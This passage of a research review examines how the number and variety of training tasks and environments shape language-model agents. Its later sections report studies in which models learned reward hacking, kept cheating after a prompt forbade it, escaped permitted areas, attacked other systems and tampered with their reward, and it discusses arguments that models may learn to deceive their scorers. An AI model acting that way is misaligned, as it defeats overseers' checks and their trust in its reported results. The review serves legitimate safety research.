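He, Chen and colleagues also found that extra tasks barely helped when the agent had few environments to train in. Writing more tasks for the same few websites, for example, would soon stop improving the agent's performance on unfamiliar ones.

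#### New worlds and new interfaces

Environments in this study can contain different worlds, such as different software repositories, apps or websites, or present the same world through different interfaces, meaning different tools or feedback. When the team separated the two, α was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for interfaces, which is close to the 0.24–0.27 for tasks. In software repair, the success rate in unseen repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1% when the team replaced 64 versions of one repository with eight versions of each of eight repositories.

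These results complicate the definition that Zhang and colleagues propose. Changing the tools or the feedback clearly creates a new set of rules, yet it helped about as much as adding tasks. Adding repositories helped most, even though a new repository may keep the same commands and kind of test, and so could count as just a new task under their definition. Developers may gain more from varying what the agent has to understand than from varying how it acts.

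The evidence on worlds covers a small range. The software experiments drew on 11 repositories, and the comparison above stopped at eight, so a developer can't use the fitted curve to estimate what a thousandth repository would add. The mathematics experiments used only one world, and α = 0.41 describes changes to its interface. He, Chen and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is general, not their values.

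### What developers buy and build

Leading developers publish little about how many environments they use, and interviews by Barber and Denain describe the market better than the totals. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Environments for mathematics and programming came first, and demand has since grown for office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and creating spreadsheets. Suppliers build imitations of well-known websites and programs for this purpose.

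A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most single tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Because a copy costs much more than a task, buyers have an incentive to use each copy for many tasks, and a spreadsheet environment might support hundreds. If the results of He, Chen and colleagues carry over, reusing copies like this prepares an agent poorly for unfamiliar software once the number of tasks is large.

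In programming, an environment often contains only one task, because a repository takes little work to set up. A developer who reports a thousand environments could therefore mean a thousand different programs or a thousand bugs in a few programs. The 1,978 environments of *Agent-World* are more comparable with one another, since each has its own database and tools, but they were generated quickly by machine rather than copied from particular products.

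Barber and Denain report that some developers use environments for supervised training as well as reward training, by turning an agent's successful attempts into examples. Companies behind the leaders tend to favour this, they report, partly because large-scale reward training is hard to run. The suppliers of these environments often don't know how their customers use them. When a new model handles unfamiliar software better, outsiders can't tell whether it learned from rewards or from examples collected in the same environments.

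### Work that is hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. How developers choose environments is one reason to expect such a gap. A supplier told Barber and Denain that AI companies focus on work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Another interviewee pointed out that some programs are much better designed than others that pass the same tests, but the tests don't reward the better design.

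Jiaxin Zhang describes a trade-off behind this between how easy a task is to set up and how easy it is to score. A program can easily check whether a refund has reached the right account, but someone first has to write an order, a return policy and a customer request that together allow only one correct result. Asking an agent to explain a software failure takes no such preparation, but the explanation is hard to score. Developers can use another language model to judge it, but that model may reward answers that merely look good. Zhang cites a learned checker for software repairs whose scores depended more on the agent's style of reasoning than on whether the repair was correct.

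Collections could therefore grow from hundreds of environments to thousands while adding hardly any open-ended work. Most of the tests in these studies also have checkable answers, so readers could not detect the omission from rising scores. Even if the gap between checkable and open-ended performance widened, skills might still transfer from checkable work, with open-ended performance improving more slowly or in ways that are harder to measure.

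Developers might narrow the gap with scoring guides like those in Mehta's customer-support environment, which let experts specify several qualities of a good result. Specifying these qualities takes far more expert time than comparing two databases. To find out how much training in checkable environments helps with open-ended tasks, researchers could train models on 10, 100 and 1,000 such environments and have experts grade their open-ended work without knowing which model produced it.

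## Experiments in which very few tasks were enough

The studies discussed so far treat extra tasks as a possible source of new skill. But pretraining may supply nearly all the skill, with later training only eliciting it, for instance by teaching the model to answer in the expected form. If so, a few tasks, or even one, might work as well as a thousand. Several experiments seem to support this, both under supervision and under reward.

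### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 tasks. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. The crowdworkers preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same pretrained model tuned on 52,000 examples.

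Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use. As evidence, they report that adding just 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

But LIMA's thousand examples cover many tasks, from answering physics questions to writing love poems, and its ablations suggest that variety helps. With a smaller model and 2,000 examples, training on varied forum questions gave significantly better results than training on how-to questions alone, although the two sources may differ in other ways too. Increasing the number of forum questions up to 16-fold brought no improvement. LIMA is therefore evidence that the number of examples matters little, which Super-NaturalInstructions had also found.

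The same distinction applies to how quickly scores rise during training. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout instruction tuning and tested each one on unseen tasks. On Super-NaturalInstructions, scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within the first 160 training examples. This looks like elicitation, since 160 examples can hardly teach much, but they would have covered about 144 different tasks if each was equally likely to come from any of the 757 training tasks.

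The order of the examples also mattered. When He, Ding and colleagues grouped the examples by task instead of shuffling them, the error on some unseen tasks stayed high for hundreds of steps and then dropped suddenly. They found that such drops occur when the model reaches training examples that closely resemble the test. This suggests that tuning did more than switch on a general tendency to follow instructions, since almost any examples should have done that early.

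### One task against hundreds

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*. Starting from the 3-billion-parameter version of T0's pretrained base model, they trained 296 separate "experts", each on one prompt from one of 36 datasets. They compared these experts with T0-3B, which was trained on the whole mixture, on T0's 11 held-out test sets.

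Seven of the 296 experts did better than T0-3B. The best was trained only on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, and averaged 54.6%, compared with 51.4% for T0-3B. It was also 1.3 points ahead on 13 BIG-bench tasks, which were not used to choose it.

However, the expert's advantage came from the three test sets that involve completing a text, where it averaged 76.8% and T0-3B averaged 62.4%. On the other eight, it trailed T0-3B by a point. Another expert, trained to summarize dialogues, beat T0-3B by 6.8 points on eight tasks that require writing, but trailed it by 9.2 points on the original 11 test sets.

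One task can therefore be enough, but the right one is hard to find. A developer who picked one of the 296 at random would have had about a 1 in 42 chance of beating the mixture. Choosing the best expert separately for each test set would have given an average of 63.4%, but that requires knowing the test results in advance. Jang and colleagues also tried a program that chose an expert by comparing its training data with 32 unlabelled test examples. It scored two points higher than T0-3B on the 11 test sets but more than five points lower on the writing tasks.

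This fits Siboni and Rostami's finding that the types of task in a mixture matter more than their number. It doesn't show that a model learns nothing from hundreds of tasks. T0's mixture included Cosmos QA, so the other tasks must have diluted or counteracted what the model learned from it about completing texts, while helping elsewhere.

### Learning the form of an answer

If tuning mainly teaches form, it should still work when the instructions contain little information or the examples are wrong. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested this by training a 770-million-parameter model on altered versions of Super-NaturalInstructions. One version reduced each classification task's definition to a list of the allowed labels and removed the definitions of all other tasks. The model did almost as well on unseen tasks as one trained with full definitions.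 In another version, the worked examples in the prompts had wrong answers in the right form. This also made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, but with 200, correct worked examples gave slightly better results.

They also compared the tuned model with random guessing among the allowed labels:

| Method | Exact answers on unseen classification tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 12.8 |
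| Guessing among the allowed labels | 42.6 |
| Tuned on one example per task | 43 |
| Tuned on 200 examples per task | 52 |

The untuned model gave an allowed label only 27% of the time, and one example per task raised this to 97%. Guessing among the allowed labels could therefore achieve about three quarters of the total gain. T0 scored poorly on this benchmark for a similar reason. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose an allowed label, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%.

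But Kung and Peng's alterations left the model other ways to work out each task. The stripped definitions came with two correct worked examples, and the wrong examples came with a full definition. In FLAN's ablation, the model trained on only inputs and outputs, and almost all the benefit disappeared. Kung and Peng's model also trained on hundreds of tasks, from which it had to learn that the allowed labels change from task to task. The experiment shows that much of what those tasks taught was superficial, but it doesn't show that a few tasks would have been enough to teach it.

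### One mathematics problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result under reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, on a single geometry problem, with 1,024 attempts at every training step. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

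The training problem can be easy. One that worked about as well asks for the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually got everything right except the last step, a cube root. The rewarded answer was 12.8, although the exact value rounds to 12.7. The model soon solved this problem nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand training steps.

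Such a problem can hardly have taught the model geometry, number theory and algebra, all of which improved. Two further results point to elicitation:

- With an answer that the model never produced, so that no attempt earned a reward, accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 64.4%.
- With no reward at all, only a term in the algorithm that encourages varied output, it reached 63.4%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues report that much of the improvement comes from correcting the format of answers, whether training uses one problem or the full set, although some problems improve results clearly beyond that. The effect also depends on the model. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, training on one problem raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.5% to 19.0%, while training on the 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%.

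In this report's terms, all 1,209 problems belong to one task, or at most a few, so the experiment compares one example with many, as in LIMA. Nearly all the tests were in mathematics. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single problem designed to combine several subjects improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than larger datasets did. But reasoning well in those sciences may draw on abilities that the model practised in pretraining, and an unfamiliar game or software environment might not.

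### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, asked whether the reward has to be correct. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five kinds of reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
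| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with any of the misleading rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%.

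Writing code more often can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 57.6%, which is about 8 of the 21 points gained. Even using code in every answer would have added less than 12 points.

Correct rewards improved Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, but random and wrong rewards brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the models worse. Shao and colleagues therefore advise testing such methods on several model families. The February 2026 revision of their paper adds that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

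#### Had the model seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rest of the gain to memorization. Many of the test problems were almost certainly in the Qwen model's pretraining data, some with solutions. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for a Llama model. Qwen completed none of the problems published after its release.

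They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random and wrong rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding answers for being inaccurate quickly ruined performance. Shao and colleagues found consistent results on the 2025 AIME competition problems, which were newer than the models' training data. There, the misleading and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

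Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that chance can bring out memorized answers because the algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, typically to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach because probabilities stop at 1. They conclude that the limit holds back uncertain tokens but never likely ones, so random updates on balance strengthen what the model was already inclined to write.

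This is still disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the limit is too weak to teach the model anything by itself, and that it mainly makes the model's output less varied. They also obtained gains from random rewards in a Llama model, where memorized answers are a much less likely explanation, and conclude that contamination can't fully explain the gains. Their tests also rely mostly on MATH-500, so the obvious next step is to repeat them on freshly generated problems.

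Improvements on old mathematics benchmarks are weak evidence in studies of task count, especially for Qwen models. This concern applies less to the central RLVE result, because programs generated the test puzzles and the models could not have memorized the answers.

### What the original model can do with more attempts

A model might fail a problem because it lacks the ability or because it rarely uses it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models before and after reward training many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

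pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reward training raises A to 80% but lowers B to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@k is:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 4 | 21% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better at a single attempt, but the original can solve more problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On one science and mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

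Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the original model's successful attempts at 25 very hard problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them, and programs rarely pass a test suite by luck. Unlike the reward-trained models, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its original at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add abilities, while the reward training they studied made existing abilities more reliable and narrowed their range.

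Most of these models had trained on a single field, often only school and competition mathematics, so the result can't show what reward training on hundreds of kinds of task would do.

### Evidence that reward can go further

NVIDIA's researchers replied with ProRL, which continued reward training for much longer and on more varied tasks. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, this expanded what the models could solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes declined. ProRL combined long training with variety, so its success can't be credited to the number of tasks. The same is true of RLVE's success with a model that had stopped improving on its old problems.

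The arithmetic experiment of Wu, Zhang and colleagues also counts against a strict ceiling. After training with correct rewards, the Qwen model scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. They suggest the trained model had learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations.

This can look like a new ability when a task takes many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it completes all ten in about 60% of attempts. The model could already do each step, but not reliably enough to finish the task. For agents that take many steps, it is therefore hard to tell whether training elicited a skill or created one.

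*KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain for an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of reward training, the agent's best of two attempts beat the original model's best of 16, and the agent solved some training questions that the original had failed in all 16. *KARL* presents this as direct evidence of new capabilities, but the original model may have been able to solve those questions occasionally. A model that solves a question in 1% of attempts will fail 16 times in a row 85% of the time. Raising its success rate from 1% to 50% would be extremely useful, but it would still be eliciting an ability the model already had.

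No number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks an ability, since even 128 attempts would usually miss a solution that it finds once in 10,000 tries. In practice, though, RL can't reinforce a solution that the model never finds during training. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on an artificial task that the original model never solved, and all four failed. All four worked on an easier version that the model solved in about 20% of attempts.

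More varied tasks may help here, as they seem to have done with the three InternBootcamp tasks that a model learned only as part of a mixture. If that is common, reward training on varied tasks can teach a model abilities it would not have discovered through many attempts at the target task.

Newer results have not settled the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and again found the crossover. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those values would match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test was that small, the fall is a single problem. The paper's conclusion that training with reward lets the model solve "essentially no problems" beyond the original model's reach needs stronger support.

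### Can elicitation explain a rising curve?

Elicitation explains large early gains well, such as those SCALER's models made with only eight environments. But tuning can't be eliciting only one thing, such as the right format, because scores would then stop rising once the model had learned it. In Super-NaturalInstructions, scores were still rising at 757 tasks, far more than a model needs to learn the form of an answer. Under reward, He, Chen and colleagues found that new environments continued to bring gains when the amount of practice was held constant.

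A broader version of elicitation does predict such curves. Suppose pretraining gave a model many separate abilities, and each training task brings out a few of them. If a share q of tasks brings out a particular ability, the chance that at least one of n random tasks does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for pass@k. Take three equally useful abilities, which one task in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000 bring out:

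| Training tasks | Average share of the abilities brought out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

Each tenfold increase adds about 30 points, which is close to log-linear growth, even though training creates no ability. A rising curve is therefore good evidence that more tasks help, but it does little to show whether they teach new skills or elicit existing ones. CoinRun's agents had no pretraining to draw on and still improved with more levels, which shows that reward on varied levels can build skill, but not that the same thing happens in language models.

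An experiment could test whether extra tasks teach a model new abilities or only elicit ones it already has. Researchers would use reward to train copies of one model on 8, 64 and 512 kinds of task, then test them on newly generated problems of other kinds. The original model would get several thousand attempts at each problem. If extra tasks only elicit existing abilities, the trained models' single-attempt scores would rise with the number of kinds of task, but the original would have solved almost all of the same problems at least once. A developer who ran out of gains would then need better pretraining. If the models trained on more kinds of task also reliably solved problems that the original never solved, elicitation would be a much less plausible explanation, and more tasks might still help.

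## Whether agents rewarded on many tasks learn to pursue the outcome itself

Extra tasks may create abilities or only elicit them, but in either case it remains unclear what an agent will use its abilities for. The steering conclusion assumes that training on many rewarded tasks teaches an agent to find means to whatever outcome a task requires. Some theorists argue that varied training strongly favors this. Others expect it to produce a collection of habits, or a model that simply follows its instructions. The experiments so far show more about which outcome an agent comes to pursue than about whether more tasks make it better at pursuing outcomes.

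### When a learned optimizer pays off

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning one that searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. Reliably producing a result doesn't make something an optimizer under this definition. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything.

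They treat training as a limited budget. It can go towards tuning the network's responses to each kind of situation, or towards building a search procedure that the network runs for itself in every situation. Let P be the budget and N the number of situations that each need a completely different policy. Let x be the amount of optimization the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the cost of building a network that can do that much. Tuning has to be divided among the N situations, while the search procedure works in all of them. The total optimization applied to each situation is therefore

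(P − f(x))/N + x.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the value of x that maximizes this total. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates.

They leave f open. Suppose that f(x) = x², so that a search procedure twice as powerful costs four times as much. Setting the derivative, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives x = N/2, at a cost of N²/4. This holds until the search procedure uses up the whole budget, at N = 2√P. With P = 10,000, the best division is as follows:

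| Situations (N) | Cost of the search procedure | Tuning per situation | Search per situation (x) | Total | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, tuned responses do nearly all the work. With 200 or more, search does everything.

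But N is the number of situations that need different policies, not the number of tasks. If 1,000 tasks fall into ten groups and one heuristic works for each group, N is 10 and search contributes almost nothing. For example, an agent could handle hundreds of software repositories by reading the error message and fixing the line listed there. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model and acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels.

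The formula also assumes that training can find the search procedure. Current methods improve a network in small steps, and a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place. A crude way to represent this is to add a fixed penalty for any search. With a penalty of 2,500 in the example above, search would be the better option only with more than 100 situations, a threshold somewhat like the one in the regression experiments. Even above that threshold, small steps might never reach a working search procedure.

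Other features of training could affect whether agents learn to search or rely on tuned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues expect a bias towards simple solutions to favour search, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn of one long maze. Limits on computing time would favour heuristics, which act faster. Storing intermediate results relaxes those limits, and a language model can do this by writing out its reasoning before acting. None of these features determines the objective of the search. Training only requires one that leads to good scores on the training tasks, and many objectives may do that.

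### What varied tasks have in common

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) imagines a powerful model trained with human feedback on tasks as different as writing software, playing games and giving business advice, and compares this with learning to predict text. A model can predict many kinds of text moderately well using rough statistics, or one narrow kind very well by memorizing, but high accuracy on many kinds at once pushes it to learn deeper principles that also work elsewhere. Cotra expects the same combination of variety and high standards to produce broad skills and creative planning under reward.

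The tasks in this scenario have little in common except that someone scores them. A model that understood its scorers could therefore do better by aiming for a high score. Because the scorers make systematic errors of judgement, this would sometimes mean deceiving them, and Cotra thinks training would push the model to do so.

Task variety is only one part of Cotra's scenario. The imaginary developer also chooses tasks that call for long-range planning and unconventional solutions, and its model learns in detail how its own training works. Four hundred sorting and arithmetic puzzles would not require such planning or solutions, or teach a model how it is trained. Cotra also presents the scenario as simplified, with a developer that takes only basic safety measures.

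In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues from the length of tasks rather than their number. Soares says a system "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of what happens inside the system. A novel engineering project runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a system that can complete such projects must keep finding ways past them. Soares regards the link between this ability and wanting as almost a tautology, because wanting in this sense is very close to general steering. On this view, an agent could hardly succeed at varied long tasks without wanting things in this sense.

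The link does not hold by definition, because an agent might complete a long project with separate routines for testing each part, recording what failed and asking for help. Such routines could handle many unforeseen obstacles and still fail at one that none of them fits. Even an agent that handles nearly everything may have no outcome of its own. If it pursues whichever of two opposite results it is asked for, it is pursuing an outcome in both cases, but the instruction determines which one.

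This possibility matters a great deal for language models, because their training tasks nearly always state the desired outcome in a prompt. If the scorer works as intended, doing what the prompt asks earns about as much reward as aiming at the score. Adding thousands of such tasks could therefore make a model better at following instructions without teaching it to pursue scores. The two aims lead to different behavior only in tasks where something other than following the instruction earns the highest score.

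### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent does not necessarily try to maximize reward, even if training maximizes it. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If an agent earns reward for eating pizza, training may make it inclined to eat pizza without making it care about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

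Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without first learning a model of its environment. These include the algorithms used to train many language models, but they don't limit what a network can learn to do. An agent can learn to track reward and respond to it within an episode. The XLand agent AdA, for example, can use its previous reward to decide what to try next. Turner's argument shows that this need not happen, but not whether training on many tasks makes it more likely.

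Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) address that question in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They also treat reward as a process of selection. Training gives more influence to computations whose actions score well. Some of these computations are what they call motivations, which favour actions that they predict will lead to a particular result. Three kinds of motivation could, in principle, achieve the highest possible score:

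- Pursuing the reward itself, or something close to it, such as influence over how the model behaves after training.
- Pursuing a long-term result that the model can bring about only if it survives training, so that scoring well is a means to it.
- Pursuing a mixture of narrower things, each of which works in some of the training tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris call this mixture a kludge.

They expect variety to work against kludges because each unfamiliar environment can strengthen a tendency to aim at the score. Suppose a model has no suitable habit for a new training environment but can work out which actions would score well. If a tendency to aim at the score influences its choice, training strengthens that tendency, while the narrow motivations gain nothing. This process depends on the model knowing something about how the developer scores it, so it is much more relevant to a language model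 than to a game-playing agent that starts from random parameters.

But a developer may use thousands of tasks and only a few kinds of reward, such as test suites and one learned judge of quality. An agent with a kludge of motivations, one for each kind of reward, could then earn full reward on every task. In this account, the variety of incentives is what matters, and adding tasks doesn't necessarily increase it. RLVE has 400 scorers, but almost all of them reward correct answers, so a single motivation to get answers right would earn reward throughout the collection.

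The outcome also depends on factors other than achieving the highest score. Mallen and Shlegeris think a bias towards simplicity might favour the first two kinds, because one motivation can cover every context, while a bias towards speed might favour kludges. They also expect pretraining to matter, because it affects which high-scoring tricks a model ever tries. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out a major omission from this account, the effect that a model's own reflection might have on its motivations.

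### Moving the coin

CoinRun offers the clearest evidence on how the variety of training tasks affects the goal that an agent learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. They ran similar tests in three other games:

| Game | What earned reward | What went with it in training | What agents did when the two came apart |
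|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching the coin | Reaching the right-hand end | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the upper right corner | Went to the corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reaching a yellow line | Reaching something yellow | Usually chose a yellow gem over a red line |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | Collected surplus keys before opening the last chests |

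The last case differs from the others because keys are a means to the reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. The test reversed this ratio, but the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use, because it had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

Training on more levels of the same kind did not teach CoinRun agents to pursue the coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports training on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues' larger network needed to perform as well on new levels as on its training levels. When the coin was moved, the trained agent reached it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it while crossing the level, and the small difference may only mean that the trained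 agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels. With 2% of levels altered, agents became much better at going for the coin, and altering more levels improved them further. The altered levels helped because running right earned nothing in them, whereas thousands of new arrangements of platforms and monsters had done little to separate the coin from the end of the level.

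In the maze, however, agents relied on their shortcut for longer. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still brought an agent close to the cheese in these mazes, whereas an agent in CoinRun could run straight past a misplaced coin. A shortcut may persist across many varied tasks if it is only slightly wrong in each new one.

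#### What the agents were steering towards

An agent that runs to the wrong place still avoids obstacles in levels it has never seen, so it has kept its skills. To distinguish such an agent from one that repeats a fixed routine, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by pursuit of some goal or by set rules. Their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit for an agent that headed for the goal's old position, and 6.7% for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

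By this measure, an agent can very effectively pursue a goal its designers never intended. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so it can't readily be used to test a language model.

Describing the agent as having a single goal may also be too simple. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of CoinRun levels permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses actions, had learned different shortcuts from the same rewards. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that such failures can happen without the network searching for anything, so CoinRun does not show that training produced a learned optimizer. They also point out that researchers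 designed many of the known examples to display the failure, so these examples are poor evidence of how often it happens.

### Tasks that reward the wrong thing

The language-model counterpart of a misplaced coin is an environment with a flawed scorer. Reward hacking in one such environment might come from a narrow trick, but if it spreads to very different environments, the model has learned something broader.

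In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming environments with flawed scorers. They designed some of the environments so that no single trick would always work. Both models learned to exploit the flaws. They also exploited flaws more often than the original models in new environments, including some outside programming, although the effect there was limited.

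The spread was uneven. In an unfamiliar environment, the models often tried their first idea and stopped, even where a little exploration would have shown them how to score highly. Yudelson and Ivanov reason that a general drive for reward would have raised scores fairly evenly wherever a scorer had flaws. They conclude that the models had learned a set of strategies and a mild tendency to use them. Training made almost no difference on tests of character and of harmful behaviour such as sabotage.

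Yudelson and Ivanov offer two opposite explanations for this. The tasks may not have been varied enough to teach a general drive, or they may have been too varied, because a model that learns two or three tricks that always work might come to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs many different tricks can learn each separately. The second explanation conflicts with the usual argument for general steering, and they consider it somewhat after the fact. They did not vary the number of environments, which would have been the way to choose between the two. Longer training might also have changed the result, and a slight penalty on long attempts may have discouraged exploration.

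Partway through training, they added a stern prohibition on reward hacking to the prompt but continued to reward it. The rate of hacking fell for a while and then recovered. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the prohibition. The models' behaviour on other tests hardly changed. Training can therefore make a model less obedient to a particular instruction when the reward persistently conflicts with it. This weakens the idea that prompted tasks will simply teach instruction-following, since that depends on scorers rewarding only what the prompt allows.

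#### Eighty flawed environments

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a much broader effect in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained an Opus-class model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models had exploited each environment in real training runs, or a quality review had found it exploitable.

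Besides cheating on programming tasks, the trained model broke out of its permitted area in simulated security tests and attacked other systems to get the answers it needed. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, it had never attacked a system without authorization. Its written reasoning after the training showed a strong focus on satisfying the grader.

This is better evidence of general steering than anything in CoinRun, because the model carried out long sequences of actions and tried to get past barriers. Its target was also quite specific, since it behaved well when a test had no evident grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. This behavior fits poorly with pursuit of a long-term aim, but it is what we would expect from a model that pursues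 the score of whatever task it is doing.

Qi and colleagues describe a single collection of 80 environments, so their experiment can't show whether the number mattered. Eight flawed environments might have had the same effect, or 80 might have been too few with a weaker model. Comparing their result with Yudelson and Ivanov's doesn't help much, since the starting models, the realism of the tasks and probably the amount of training all differed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports an intermediate result, that learned exploits can transfer to other tasks in "structured but limited ways".

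#### A small share of bad tasks

Altering 2% of levels was enough to change what CoinRun agents pursued, so flawed environments may matter even when they are rare. In these environments, following the prompt and pursuing the score lead to different behavior, and only an agent that pursues the score earns full reward in all of them. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and it reinstated them only after fixing them.

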